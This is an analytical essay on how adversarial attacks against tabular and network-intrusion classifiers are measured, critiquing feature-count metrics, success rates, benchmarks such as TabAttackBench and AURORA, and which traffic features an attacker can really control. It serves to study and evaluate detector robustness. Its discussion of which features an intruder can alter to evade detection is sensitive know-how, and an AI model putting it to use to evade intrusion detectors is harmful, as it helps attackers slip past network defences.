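Suppose a researcher attacks ten malicious rows and lets the attack alter up to ten features in each. It fails on four rows and returns them unchanged. It succeeds on the other six, altering 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 10 features. All of these summaries are correct:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean over all ten samples | 1.8 |
| Mean over the six successes | 3 |
| Median over all ten samples | 1 |
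| Median over the six successes | 2 |
| Share of all samples fooled with at most two changes | 50% |

The mean over all samples is lower than the mean over successes only because failures count as zero. An attack could therefore improve its mean by failing more often, and one that never succeeded would score zero, the best possible result. The mean over successes avoids this problem, but it is 3 even though five of the six successes needed at most two changes, because the remaining row needed ten. The median over successes is 2, and it would still be 2 if that row had needed only three changes.

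Some attacks return a modified row when they fail. If JSMA reaches its limit without succeeding, for example, the software may return the last attempt. If the four failures had each changed the full ten features allowed, the mean over all samples would be 5.8 instead of 1.8.

This ambiguity affects real results. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested a version of JSMA that could make up to 25 changes. On one malware dataset it altered an average of 1.89 features and evaded the classifier 33% of the time. On another it altered 13.57 and always succeeded. The lower number looks like the sparser attack, but it comes from the dataset where two-thirds of the attempts failed. The paper describes its figure as the average over "all adversarial examples", which could mean all attempts or only the successful ones. If the failures count as unchanged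 rows, the successes needed an average of about 5.7 changes. (The failures can't all have counted as 25 changes, because they alone would then have raised the average to nearly 17.)

Rows that the model already gets wrong cause another problem, since an attack can "succeed" on them without changing anything. Of 11,272 test rows from NSL-KDD, Sheatsley and colleagues excluded 4,856 that were benign and 2,532 that the model already mistook for benign, then attacked the remaining 3,884. The attack fooled the model on nearly all of these, so failures can hardly have affected their average.

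In the 2024 study, by contrast, He and colleagues define the success rate as the share of altered rows that the model misclassifies, including any that it misclassified before. This matters a lot for the linear model in the breast cancer example, a linear support vector classifier. The table compares its ordinary error rate, calculated from its published accuracy, with the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack:

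| Dataset | Errors without an attack | Carlini–Wagner "success rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.65% | 14.76% |
| German Credit | 19.50% | 18.23% |
| COMPAS | 20.03% | 20.81% |
| Diabetes | 23.38% | 25.78% |
| Breast Cancer | 2.63% | 4.69% |

The two columns are almost the same, so the attack probably fooled this model on very few rows, if any. The small gaps may arise because the attacks ran on slightly fewer rows than the accuracy test, for instance 1,408 instead of 1,443 on COMPAS. He and colleagues attributed the low success rates to the model's loss function, which doesn't suit the attack. They excluded any attack that succeeded less than 30% of the time from their comparison. This sensible rule removed all five of these results, but a threshold that ignores the model's own error rate could let through an attack that does nothing to a weaker model.

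### Success rate at each number of changes

A fuller way to report the result is to give the success rate for every number of features that the attacker may alter. For the ten samples it looks like this:

| Features the attacker may alter | Samples fooled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 to 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 60% |

A curve of these numbers climbs quickly to 50%, stays flat and then rises once more. It never reaches 100%, which shows that some attacks failed, and the row that needed ten changes appears as a late step instead of distorting an average. The curve is also the most useful form for considering a particular attacker. If the attacker can alter only two features, the relevant success rate is 50%, regardless of the mean number of changes.

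A curve makes it harder for a weak attack to look good. Another attack might fool two of the ten rows with one change each and fail on the rest. Its mean over successes would be 1, compared with 3 for the original attack, and its mean over all samples would be 0.2. But the original attack fools at least as many rows at every limit on the number of changes, so it is the better attack.

A curve drawn from a single run shows what the attack did under one setting, so it can understate what an attacker could do. An attack that altered ten features may have stopped at the first combination that worked, and it might have found a set of three if the researcher had limited it to three. Running the attack again at each limit gives a better estimate but takes more computing time.

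In network research, Mohammadian and colleagues report something close to this curve. Their masked FGSM was more successful with all 76 features of CIC-IDS2017 than with 24 or 14. However, they chose the features in fixed groups, so their results depend on which features were changed as well as how many. For example, the 16 features that describe packet contents gave a success rate of 12.55%, while the 27 that describe timing gave only 10.81%. A proper curve requires an attack that can pick the best features at each limit.

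The average over all traffic, most of it benign, also didn't show the large differences between kinds of traffic. With the 24 forward statistics, the attack changed the classification of 82% of distributed denial-of-service flows but less than 5% of benign flows. An intruder would want a separate curve for the kind of malicious traffic they send.

### TabAttackBench

TabAttackBench is a much wider comparison, with five attacks on four models and eleven datasets. Three of the attacks limit ℓ∞. These are FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD but starts from the original row. The other two, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, are designed to keep ℓ2 small. The models are logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers designed for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. None of the datasets contains network traffic. Eight contain only numbers, while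 Adult, COMPAS and Electricity also contain categories.

He and colleagues define their measure as an average number of altered features but report it as a percentage, and for categories the percentage refers to encoded columns:

| Attack | Features altered, numeric datasets | Category columns altered, three neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and BIM | about 80–100% | 0–1% |
| PGD | about 80–100%, often 99–100% | about 50% |
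| DeepFool | usually 17–80% | 0–0.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | mostly 50–74%, but 5–28% on MiniBooNE and sometimes 0% | 0–1% |

The first column of results is roughly what we would expect from the design of the attacks. The ℓ∞ attacks changed nearly every feature, whether a dataset had five features or 50. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner changed fewer, although neither is designed to reduce the number of altered features. On the breast cancer data, all five attacks altered more than 80% of the features.

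He et al. conclude that the Carlini–Wagner attack is more selective on larger datasets, because it altered 5–28% of the features in MiniBooNE, a particle physics dataset, and 50–74% in smaller ones such as phoneme, a speech dataset. Converting the percentages to counts weakens this conclusion, because the attack altered at least as many features in MiniBooNE as in phoneme. MiniBooNE has 50 features, so the attack altered 2.5 to 14 of them on average, while phoneme has only five, of which it altered 2.5 to 3.7.

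Adult's eight categorical features fill 99 columns, and switching all eight would alter 16 columns, or 16%. PGD altered about half of the columns, so many of its rows must have contained fractional categories or several categories at once. He et al. interpret this as an ability to change categories that the other attacks lack. But PGD's random start moves every column before the attack computes a gradient. If the software then clips values to between 0 and 1, about half of these changes disappear, which would account for the 50% in the table. FGSM and BIM have no random start, so they would not change the category columns if the neural networks' gradients there were zero. Against logistic regression, where those gradients are not zero, FGSM, BIM and PGD all altered 40–52% of the category columns. If this explanation is right, most attacks changed few categories because of how the models process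 them, and an attacker who tried whole categories one by one might do much better.

### Did the Carlini–Wagner attack work?

The Carlini–Wagner attack has the lowest percentages of altered features in TabAttackBench. Against logistic regression, it altered 0% of the features on phoneme and on jm1, a software-defect dataset. The average distance between original and altered rows on phoneme was also zero. A model gives the same prediction for an unchanged row, so the attack can have changed logistic regression's predictions on very few rows, if any. Logistic regression misclassifies 29% of the phoneme test rows without an attack, and the benchmark's success formula would count all of those as successful attacks.

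On Electricity, by contrast, the attack succeeded almost every time against three of the four models, and it altered 64–69% of the seven numeric features, or between four and five of them.

On Adult and COMPAS the attack altered only 0–2% of all columns for most models, and He and colleagues describe it as much less effective there than the ℓ∞ attacks. The figure is low partly because of the encoding, since altering every numeric feature in Adult would change only 6% of the columns, and probably also because the attack sometimes failed. The benchmark gave it ten optimisation steps in each phase of its search, which may be too few.

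The 5–28% on MiniBooNE is harder to interpret. He et al. found that the Carlini–Wagner results across the benchmark form two clusters, one of successful attacks and one of unsuccessful attacks, both with small changes. If the MiniBooNE average covers both kinds, the count for successful attacks could be much higher. Checking this would require a separate average for successful attacks or a full curve.

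### Outlier rates

TabAttackBench also reports how often the altered rows were outliers, meaning that their Mahalanobis distance exceeded a statistical threshold. This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies and how features vary together, so raising two features that usually rise together counts for less than raising one and lowering the other.

| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
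|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |
| house_16H | nearly 100% | 38–74% | 36–65% |
| jm1 | 100% | 52–83% | 16–78% |

Attacks that alter fewer features seem to do better by these numbers, but the ℓ∞ attacks also made large changes. The benchmark let them move each feature by up to 0.3, or 30% of its range. Some results also show the opposite pattern. BIM, which alters most features, produced outliers only 11% of the time against TabTransformer on phoneme. The Carlini–Wagner attack altered at most 28% of the features on MiniBooNE, yet 20–79% of the rows it produced were outliers.

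Failed attacks probably lower these rates too. He and colleagues describe the measure as a distance from the original dataset. Their formula instead gives the distance between an altered row and its own original, so an unchanged row has a distance of zero and can never be an outlier.

They then combine the share of altered features, the ℓ2 distance, the outlier rate and a measure of changes to narrowly distributed features into one "imperceptibility score", where lower is better. The score is a harmonic mean, so one very good result can hide three poor ones. For example, three results of 0.7 and one of 0.01 have a harmonic mean of 0.04, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.53. DeepFool had the best balance between success and this score, but the separate measures are a safer guide.

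### The same count for very different changes

In the 2024 study, He and colleagues reported counts instead of percentages. They tested FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and LowProFool, which is designed to favour less conspicuous features, on three models and five datasets. Excluding the Carlini–Wagner results that missed the 30% threshold, every attack altered nearly all the features in the two numeric datasets, with between 7.4 and 8 of the 8 changed in Diabetes and at least 29.8 of the 30 in Breast Cancer. They warn that such counts are comparable only within one dataset, because datasets have different numbers of features.

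Even within one dataset, attacks that alter almost the same number of features may move the rows by very different distances. Against the neural network on Breast Cancer, FGSM altered 29.84 features and Carlini–Wagner 29.81, but FGSM moved the rows about five times as far, with an average ℓ2 distance of 1.42 compared with 0.28.

An attack that alters few features can still change them drastically. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, DeepFool altered an average of 3.9 features against logistic regression. In one case it changed a man's age from 80 to 18 and his number of prior offences from 0 to 38. It also raised his length of stay from 0 to 799 and changed his race, but left him in the age group "Greater than 45".

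### Which features change most often

Another method counts how often an attack alters each feature across all samples. Wang (2018), in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, used this count on NSL-KDD to explore the roles of individual features. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review, reports that Wang ran FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner against a neural network and found that the attacks relied mainly on seven features. Wang argued that these features need better protection and discussed how an attacker could change each one by hand.

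The seven features may not all change in the same sample. An attack might alter all seven in every row, or only one per row, with the altered feature varying between rows. The first attack requires control of seven features at once, while the second requires control of only one at a time. To distinguish these cases, a paper has to report how many features change in each sample as well as the total for each feature. Dense attacks such as FGSM add one to almost every feature's total, so they also contribute little to such a ranking unless it accounts for the size of the changes.

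According to the review, Wang considered JSMA the most realistic of the attacks because it altered few features, though FGSM did more damage. The model's AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell from 0.94 to 0.44 under FGSM, 0.50 under JSMA and 0.80 under Carlini–Wagner.

A feature can also rank highly because of a quirk in the data. Sheatsley and colleagues examined the features their attack altered most often on NSL-KDD and found that rows with the chat service IRC and many file accesses were overwhelmingly benign, and that the attack had learned to imitate those rows. They also used the totals to build a simpler attack, which finds the features altered most often in one half of the test data and changes them in the other half.

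### What AURORA reports

AURORA, the tool from Silva and colleagues, is a more recent attempt to standardise such tests. They tried it on a decision-tree model for network intrusion detection with only four features: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. For each attack, AURORA reports the model's accuracy before and after, the share of answers that changed, the success rate for a chosen target class, the computing time and the typical distance between original and altered rows. These are some of the results for 1,000 rows when any change of answer would do:

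| Attack | Distance | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, no repair | 147.22 | 81.8% |
| HopSkipJump, repaired | 4.0 | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack, no repair | 147.22 | 68.8% |
| Boundary Attack, repaired | 2.0 | 9.4% |
| A2PM, with limits on each feature | 2.05 | 89.2% |
| Zeroth Order Optimization | 0.0 | 0% |

Showing the two columns together keeps readers from mistaking a small average for a successful attack. Zeroth Order Optimization, for example, has the smallest distance but never worked. AURORA compares the model's answers before and after the attack, so rows that were already wrong don't inflate the share of changed answers.

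AURORA also gives less weight to rows that lie too far from the original. This lowers the unrepaired HopSkipJump result from 81.8% to 0.12%. Without repair, the attack had put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain only 0 or 1. But discounting attacks also makes a model look more robust. The model's overall robustness score was 83 out of 100 against the unrepaired attacks and 65 against the attacks suited to tables. The worst-case scores for the two sets were 73 and 13. Silva and colleagues warn that a user who tests with unsuitable attacks could therefore misjudge a model.

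The report does not include the number of altered features in each row, but readers can partly infer it from the distance, because each category switch adds 2. A distance of 2.0 suggests that an attack typically switched either the protocol or the connection state, and 4.0 suggests that it switched both. The number of bytes or the longest gap may also have changed slightly, which would barely affect the distance. AURORA charts how often each category changed, but it counts encoded columns, so one switch appears as two changes. It starts to discount a row only above a distance limit, which was about 4.03 in this test, so an attack could switch both categories without any penalty.

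## Whether the attacker controls the features that the attack changes

Many researchers treat a low feature count as a sign that an attack could work in practice. Clements and colleagues, whose attack on Kitsune altered about one feature, consider ℓ0 the most appropriate of the four measures for network security because a low value means few extracted features change. Sheatsley and colleagues use ℓ0 partly to represent an attacker who controls only some features. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) call JSMA's attacks more realistic than FGSM's because JSMA alters a small percentage of the features at a time, while FGSM alters all of them.

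The argument behind these remarks is sound only if the attacker controls the altered features, can change them separately, and can reduce effort or risk by changing fewer of them.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They argue that a sparse attack is not necessarily realistic, and that realism depends instead on distinguishing the features an attacker can control from derived features.

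To check whether an attacker controls the features that changed, a reader needs to know which features they are and what determines their values. Papers often leave this out. Clements and colleagues report how many of Kitsune's statistics changed but not which ones, so readers can't tell from the paper whether an attacker could have changed them.

The industrial study by Anthi and colleagues has a similar gap, because it describes no limit on which features JSMA could change. Its data came from a scaled-down power grid and had 128 features. Of these, 116 are electrical measurements, 29 from each of four measuring units, and the other 12 come from logs and security alerts. An intruder who had taken over one unit might be able to falsify all 29 of its readings. JSMA could instead select one reading from each unit, a much sparser change that would require taking over all four. The study's results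 don't account for which units an intruder controls, although it did vary how many features JSMA could change and by how much. At one setting, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) labelled 44% of the altered malicious rows as benign, compared with 5% at another setting that allowed more and larger changes.

### A budget and a fixed set

A limit on how many features an attacker can change is easy to confuse with a limit on which ones. A budget lets the attacker change any features, up to k in total, so the only condition is ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k. A fixed set C contains the features that the attacker controls. The attacker can change any number of these but no others, so δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside C.

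NSL-KDD has 41 original features. An attack with a budget of five can choose among 749,398 different sets of five features, and it can choose a new set for every row. An attacker who controls only five particular features is limited to those same five for every row.

The fixed set may be larger than five. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, judges that an attacker directly controls 20 of the 41 features. Of the 749,398 possible sets of five features, 15,504 (about 2%) lie entirely within those 20. A sparse attack picks features for their effect on the model rather than at random, but there is no general reason to expect the attacker to control the most influential ones.

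Suppose a detector relies heavily on how long the server takes to reply. A sparse attack might evade it by lowering this one value, but someone who controls only the client cannot do this, because the server and the network determine the reply time. Overloading the server could only raise it. Another attack might alter 40 features that all describe the sizes and timing of the attacker's own packets. The attacker controls these features, so the attack is feasible as far as control is concerned.

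An attacker who loses control of one feature may have to change more of the others. The linear detector described earlier had weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the attacker had to lower the score by 0.8. If each feature can fall by at most 0.2, an attacker who controls all four needs to change only the first, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Without control of the first feature, the attacker has to lower all three of the others by the full 0.2, which gives 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.8. If the limit is 0.15, an attacker who controls all four features can succeed by changing the first two, but one who doesn't control the first can't succeed.

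A small budget is therefore a poor model of limited control, because it excludes the three-feature attack that the weaker attacker could carry out and allows the one-feature attack that they could not.

### Adding the rules of the protocol

Sheatsley and colleagues knew that limiting the number of changed features was not enough, and they built some of the rules of network traffic into their attack. They wanted to test whether such rules make a model harder to fool.

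Sheatsley and colleagues derived the rules from the training data. In NSL-KDD, they treated the transport protocol as a "primary feature", meaning that its value limits the values other features can take. The attack may use a column in a row if at least one training row with the same protocol uses it. This allows 112 of the encoded columns in TCP rows, 27 in UDP rows and 29 in ICMP rows.

Their adaptive JSMA differs from the original in two ways. The original moves features either only up or only down, as the researcher chooses in advance. The adaptive version considers both directions for each feature and takes the more useful one. It then checks the change against the rules. For example, the attack might switch a row's service from TFTP, a file-transfer service that uses UDP, to FTP, which uses TCP. The algorithm would then switch the protocol to TCP as well and set to zero every column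 that TCP rows don't use.

These extra changes count towards the average of 4.18 altered features. The features here are encoded columns, so switching the service and the protocol would already change four. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time even with the rules in place, and Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints do not appear to make a model robust.

The rules ensure that a row looks legal, but not that the attacker could produce it. For example, FTP over TCP is ordinary traffic, but an intruder exploiting a weakness in a UDP service can't reach that service over TCP, so the altered row describes a different connection. The learned rules also restrict only the choice of columns for each protocol, and don't check whether a byte count agrees with a packet count.

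The same difficulty affects their simpler attack, a universal perturbation that makes identical changes to every row. Changing as few as three features sometimes made the model misclassify more than 80% of the test rows. Perturbations of six to nine features also fooled most of the other kinds of model they tried more than 70% of the time, although the attack had never used those models.

A universal perturbation changes the same features every time, which makes it more like a fixed set than a budget, but Sheatsley and colleagues selected those features for their effect on the model. The three-feature version probably included the switch to the chat service IRC, the increase in file accesses, or both. Someone attacking a web server can't switch the connection to IRC and still reach the server.

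### Random sets of controllable features

Sheatsley and colleagues also tested the more direct objection that adversarial examples may be impossible without changing the features that make something an attack. Those features may have to stay the same for the attack to keep working.

Sheatsley and colleagues froze features at random, because deciding which features an attacker controls would have been contentious. They trained a new model on NSL-KDD and selected the 100 rows from each of the four attack classes that it classified most confidently. One class had only 17 correctly classified rows, which left 317 in total. For each number of frozen features from 1 to 41, they tried every possible set if there were no more than 1,500, and a random sample of 1,500 otherwise. This gave 55,723 sets, each tried on all 317 rows, for a total of about 17.7 million attempted adversarial examples. Freezing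 a categorical feature froze all of its encoded columns, so the counts of frozen features refer to the original features.

The success rate began to fall noticeably when the attacker controlled only about 12 features. With five, the attack still succeeded slightly less than half the time, even though the model had classified the rows with confidence. This is good evidence that a model can be fooled through many different combinations of features.

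An average over random sets of features is weaker evidence about any particular attacker, because it can hide large differences between sets. Suppose that five of the 41 features were each enough to fool the model and the other 36 had no effect. A random set of five would include at least one useful feature 49.7% of the time, almost exactly the reported success rate, and a random set of 12 would include one 84% of the time. But an attacker who controlled only the other 36 features would never succeed. The real model is surely less tidy, but the average alone can't rule out something similar. A more useful experiment would freeze the features that a network attacker can't control.

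All 17.7 million examples were also edited rows. Sheatsley and colleagues' definition requires an altered attack to keep its behaviour, so a denial-of-service attack must still deny service, but they did not test this on a network. They explain that the test network would have to resemble the one that produced the dataset, which is hard to arrange for traffic as old as NSL-KDD's. Success is also hard to measure for some attacks. When an intruder scans a network for information, it is difficult to say whether the information was useful. These reasons are fair, but without the test it is unknown how many of the rows any working attack could produce.

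*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), a follow-up from the same research group, reports that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from PGD broke rules learned from the data. Adjusting these examples to obey the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy in one domain. The researchers concluded that constrained domains are inherently more robust and that attackers probably have fewer options than people had thought. Some of the difference from the 2020 result may come from the method, since repairing a finished perturbation tends to weaken an attack more than applying the same rules during the search.

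### Where studies draw the line

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, lists the features that the attacker may change. For NSL-KDD, it treats 29 encoded columns as mutable and 93 as immutable. The immutable columns include the protocol, service and connection flag, because changing any of these would stop the traffic from working. This rules out the switches from UDP to TCP that Sheatsley and colleagues allowed on the same dataset in the same year.

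The attacker may change 29 of the 41 original features, or 71%, but only 24% of the columns. This difference is another effect of the encoding, because the three categorical features account for 84 of the 93 immutable columns. Only nine of the other 38 features are immutable.

Even when an attacker controls a feature, they may be able to change it in only one direction. On NSL-KDD, Alhajjar and colleagues generally allow the attacker to increase a mutable feature but not to decrease it. An attacker can add bytes to a connection, for example by inserting empty packets, but removing bytes might break the attack. The ban on decreases would prevent every attack in the linear example, where the attacker has to lower the features. On UNSW-NB15, where 23 of 196 encoded columns are mutable, the attacker may also decrease some features. One is the time-to-live value, which the sender can set freely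 and which limits how many network devices can forward a packet.

Alhajjar and colleagues argue that changes to network traffic don't need to be minimal, because people notice large changes in traffic less easily than in an image, so they didn't try to keep the number of changed features low. Their simplest method made random changes to at most 15 features in each row, tried 250 versions and kept the best. Across eleven models, this raised the average share of malicious NSL-KDD rows classified as normal from 37% without an attack to 58%. The most successful of their three more sophisticated methods raised it to 66%.

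The results behind these averages vary widely between models. One method raised the rate for a support vector machine from 36% to almost 100%, while another reduced the rate for gradient boosting, a tree-based model, from 32% to 1%. The drop probably occurred because the second method's search targeted a vote among four other models, and an attacker who controls many features still has to know which way to change them.

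Li divides features into three groups. The attacker's own machine alone determines the directly controllable ones, such as the number of bytes it sends. Indirectly controllable features summarise several connections or longer-term behaviour, so the attacker can influence them only by behaving differently for a while. The server, the network or the monitoring system determines the uncontrollable ones. The counts for five datasets are:

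| Dataset | Directly controllable | Indirectly controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 32 | 24 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

For NSL-KDD, the first two groups add up to 29 features, coincidentally the same number that Alhajjar and colleagues found. The features themselves differ, because Li counts flags as directly controllable, while Alhajjar and colleagues freeze the connection flag.

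Disagreements like this are common, even among studies from the same year:

- **TCP flags** are markers in a packet that open, acknowledge or close a connection. Li treats them as directly controllable, as do *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) and *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026). Zaro leaves them unchanged. The sender does write the flags on its own packets, but a connection won't open without the right ones.
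- **Window size** is the amount of data that a machine is ready to receive. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* counts it as directly controllable, while Zaro leaves the initial window sizes unchanged.
- **Gaps between packets** in the whole flow are controllable according to Zaro but only indirectly controllable according to Li. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* makes a finer distinction. On two datasets it counts the gaps between the attacker's own packets as directly controllable, because the attacker schedules them.
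- **The number of packets from the server** is modifiable in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) but not in Zaro's or Li's studies. A client can often make a server send more packets by asking for more data, but it can't set the number.

Most of these disagreements are about what counts as control. An attacker may be able to set a feature's value exactly, move it in only one direction, or influence it only by replacing the software that normally handles the connection. A list that labels each feature as either controllable or not leaves out these differences.

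The choice of which features to count as under the attacker's control matters most for sparse attacks. An attack that alters only a count of TCP flags is feasible by Li's list and impossible by Zaro's. An attack that changes 40 features would lose only a few of those changes and might still succeed.

### Forty-two controllable features

Zaro's study shows what can happen when an attacker may change many features but only those on a fixed list. Researchers sometimes use altered versions of known attacks as substitutes for new kinds of attack, and Zaro mainly tested whether a detector that copes with the altered attacks also copes with new ones.

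Zaro trained four detectors on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data: two that combine many decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks. Each had an alert threshold that about 1% of benign flows would exceed. Zaro then altered malicious flows in several ways, from random changes to PGD. One of the strongest attacks was SimBA, which needs only the detector's scores. It moves the 42 controllable features one at a time, up or down by the full permitted amount, and keeps any move that lowers the score. To test the detectors on new kinds of attack, Zaro retrained them with one of six attack families left out, such as port scans, and measured how many flows from that family they detected.

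These are the shares of malicious flows that each detector still caught:

| Detector | Strongest attack, budget up to 0.2 | SimBA, budget of 0.5 | Family left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 99.8% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.3% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

Zaro's main conclusion is that a detector's resistance to altered attacks greatly overstates how well it will recognise new ones. The gap was 24 to 72 percentage points.

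The first two columns of results are more relevant to control. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and the attacker could do this to all 42 at once, yet almost no flows evaded the tree-based detectors. A weak search doesn't explain this, because Zaro also used an exact method that either finds a successful combination or proves that none exists within the limits. At a budget of 0.2, it proved that at least 99.8% of the tested flows could not evade the random forest and practically 100% could not evade XGBoost.

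Zaro suggests, but has not verified, that the trees rely on the server's responses and the TCP flags, which the attacker is not allowed to change. If so, an unrestricted sparse attack might have fooled the same detectors by changing one or two of those features, and it would have looked more practical because it changed so few.

The two neural networks were much easier to fool with a budget of 0.5, which lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about five. Zaro treats this as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

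Even this list of features overstates the attacker's control. Only 20 of the 42 features describe only the packets that the attacker's machine sends. The other 22, such as the mean packet length and the number of bytes per second, describe the whole flow, including the server's replies, so an attacker can influence them only through one side of the exchange. Zaro acknowledges this and points out that a stricter list would make the detectors look even more robust.

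A permitted feature can also end up with an impossible value. Zaro checked eight formulas that hold in every unaltered flow, for example that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. Depending on the attack and its budget, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke a formula involving a changed feature. Zaro repeated most of the attacks while recalculating these features after every step. The results for SimBA at a budget of 0.5 barely changed, so the inconsistencies had not made that attack much stronger. Even after recalculation, the altered flows might not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

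Li also calls control necessary but not sufficient. Li's attacks change only features that the attacker can control directly, but the changes may still produce a fractional number of packets, contradictory values or an attack that no longer works.

Li's results also allow a comparison of three attack methods that could change the same fixed set of features. Li developed the attacks on an XGBoost model and then tried the altered rows on other models, including language models that received each row as text. The greedy method changed the single most useful feature at each of ten steps, so it could alter at most ten features. The other two, a version of PGD and a method based on random sampling, estimated the effects of all the controllable features and could change many of them at once. The greedy method was less successful in all 27 valid combinations of language model and dataset, and in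 nine of the ten combinations with conventional models.

A tiny change to a feature often has no effect on a tree-based model, so Li's version of PGD may also have left many features unchanged. The result is therefore an imperfect test of sparse against dense attacks, but it doesn't support the idea that an attacker with limited control does best by changing as few features as possible.

### Altered addresses

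A comparison on industrial network traffic is the clearest case of a dense attack failing because the attacker lacks control over features it changes. *Crafting Adversarial Samples for Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Huertas Celdrán, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2021) compares existing attacks with its own Selective and Iterative Gradient Sign Method (SIGSM) on Electra, a dataset recorded at a substation that supplies electric trains.

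According to the review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, FGSM and BIM changed every feature, including the MAC and IP addresses that network devices use to deliver packets, while SIGSM changed only the packets' data. The detector misclassified samples from all the attacks, but Huertas Celdrán and colleagues report that network devices could interpret and deliver only SIGSM's samples.

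SIGSM succeeded because it left the addresses alone, not because it changed fewer features than the method that failed. Even a sparse attack that altered only the destination address would fail, because its packets would not reach the intended device.

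## Why one change to traffic alters several features

An attacker who controls every feature that an attack alters may still be unable to change them one at a time. An attack on a table can change only one column, but an attacker who sends packets usually can't change only one feature, because the feature extractor calculates many features from the same few packets.

### Five packets

Suppose an attacker sends five packets of 100, 100, 200, 300 and 300 bytes over two seconds. This example leaves out the server's replies for now. The attacker then enlarges the third packet from 200 bytes to 400, perhaps by adding padding that the receiving program discards.

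| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Packets | 5 | 5 |
| Duration | 2 s | 2 s |
| Packets per second | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Smallest packet | 100 | 100 |
| Total bytes | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Mean packet size | 200 | 240 |
| Largest packet | 300 | 400 |
| Standard deviation of packet size | 89.4 | 120 |
| Bytes per second | 500 | 600 |

One action has altered five of the nine features. Some of these changes depend on which packet grew. If the attacker had added the 200 bytes to the first packet, the largest packet would still be 300 bytes and the standard deviation would have fallen to 80. Other changes are harder to avoid. The mean is the total divided by the number of packets, so the attacker can raise it only by sending more bytes or fewer packets.

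Suppose an attack edits the row directly, raising the mean from 200 to 240 and leaving the other eight features alone. Five packets with a mean of 240 bytes contain 1,200 bytes, but the total in the row is still 1,000, so no traffic can produce this row.

Simple repairs don't fix this problem. After each perturbation, Zaro clips values to the range in the training data, rounds whole-number features and reorders each minimum, mean and maximum so that the mean lies between the other two. These steps would leave the impossible row unchanged because its mean of 240 already lies between its minimum of 100 and its maximum of 300.

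Some contradictions are hard to spot even if you know the formulas. Suppose the attack raises only the maximum packet size, from 300 bytes to 400. The total is still five times the mean, and the rates still match the duration. But one packet of 400 bytes and one of 100 leave 500 bytes for the other three packets. The standard deviation must then be at least 103, however those 500 bytes are divided, but the row still has 89.4.

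The two edited rows each change one feature, but both are impossible. The padded packet changes five, and anyone who can pad a packet can produce it. Ranking these attacks from fewest to most features changed would put the impossible ones first.

### Features, quantities and actions

There are three different things to count here:

- Features altered is the usual feature count.
- Independent quantities altered is the smallest number of altered features from which one could calculate the other altered ones, using the unaltered features where necessary. For the enlarged packet this is three: the total, the largest packet and the standard deviation. The mean and the bytes per second follow from the total, the packet count and the duration.
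- Actions is the number of packets that the attacker resizes, delays, adds or removes.

The same five packets show how little these counts have to do with one another:

| Change to the traffic | Features altered | Independent quantities | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 200 bytes to the third packet | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Delay the last packet by half a second | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Insert a sixth packet of 200 bytes | 5 | 2 | 1 |
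| Add 40 bytes to every packet | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Move 50 bytes from the third packet to the second | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Swap the sizes of the first and last packets | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Moving 50 bytes alters only one feature, the standard deviation, which falls from 89.4 to 83.7. No change that affects the row can alter fewer features, but this one requires two actions because the second has to cancel the effect of the first on the total.

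Researchers often name an action after the one feature it is meant to change. For example, *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) describes inserting a packet as a strategy that targets the packet count, which might rise from 10 to 11. But in the five-packet connection, inserting a packet also changes the total, the standard deviation and both rates.

The feature count also depends on how many columns repeat the same information. The CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset includes the variance of packet size, which is the square of the standard deviation, and an average packet size alongside the mean. If the table included these two columns, enlarging the third packet would alter seven features instead of five, though it would still be one action and alter three independent quantities.

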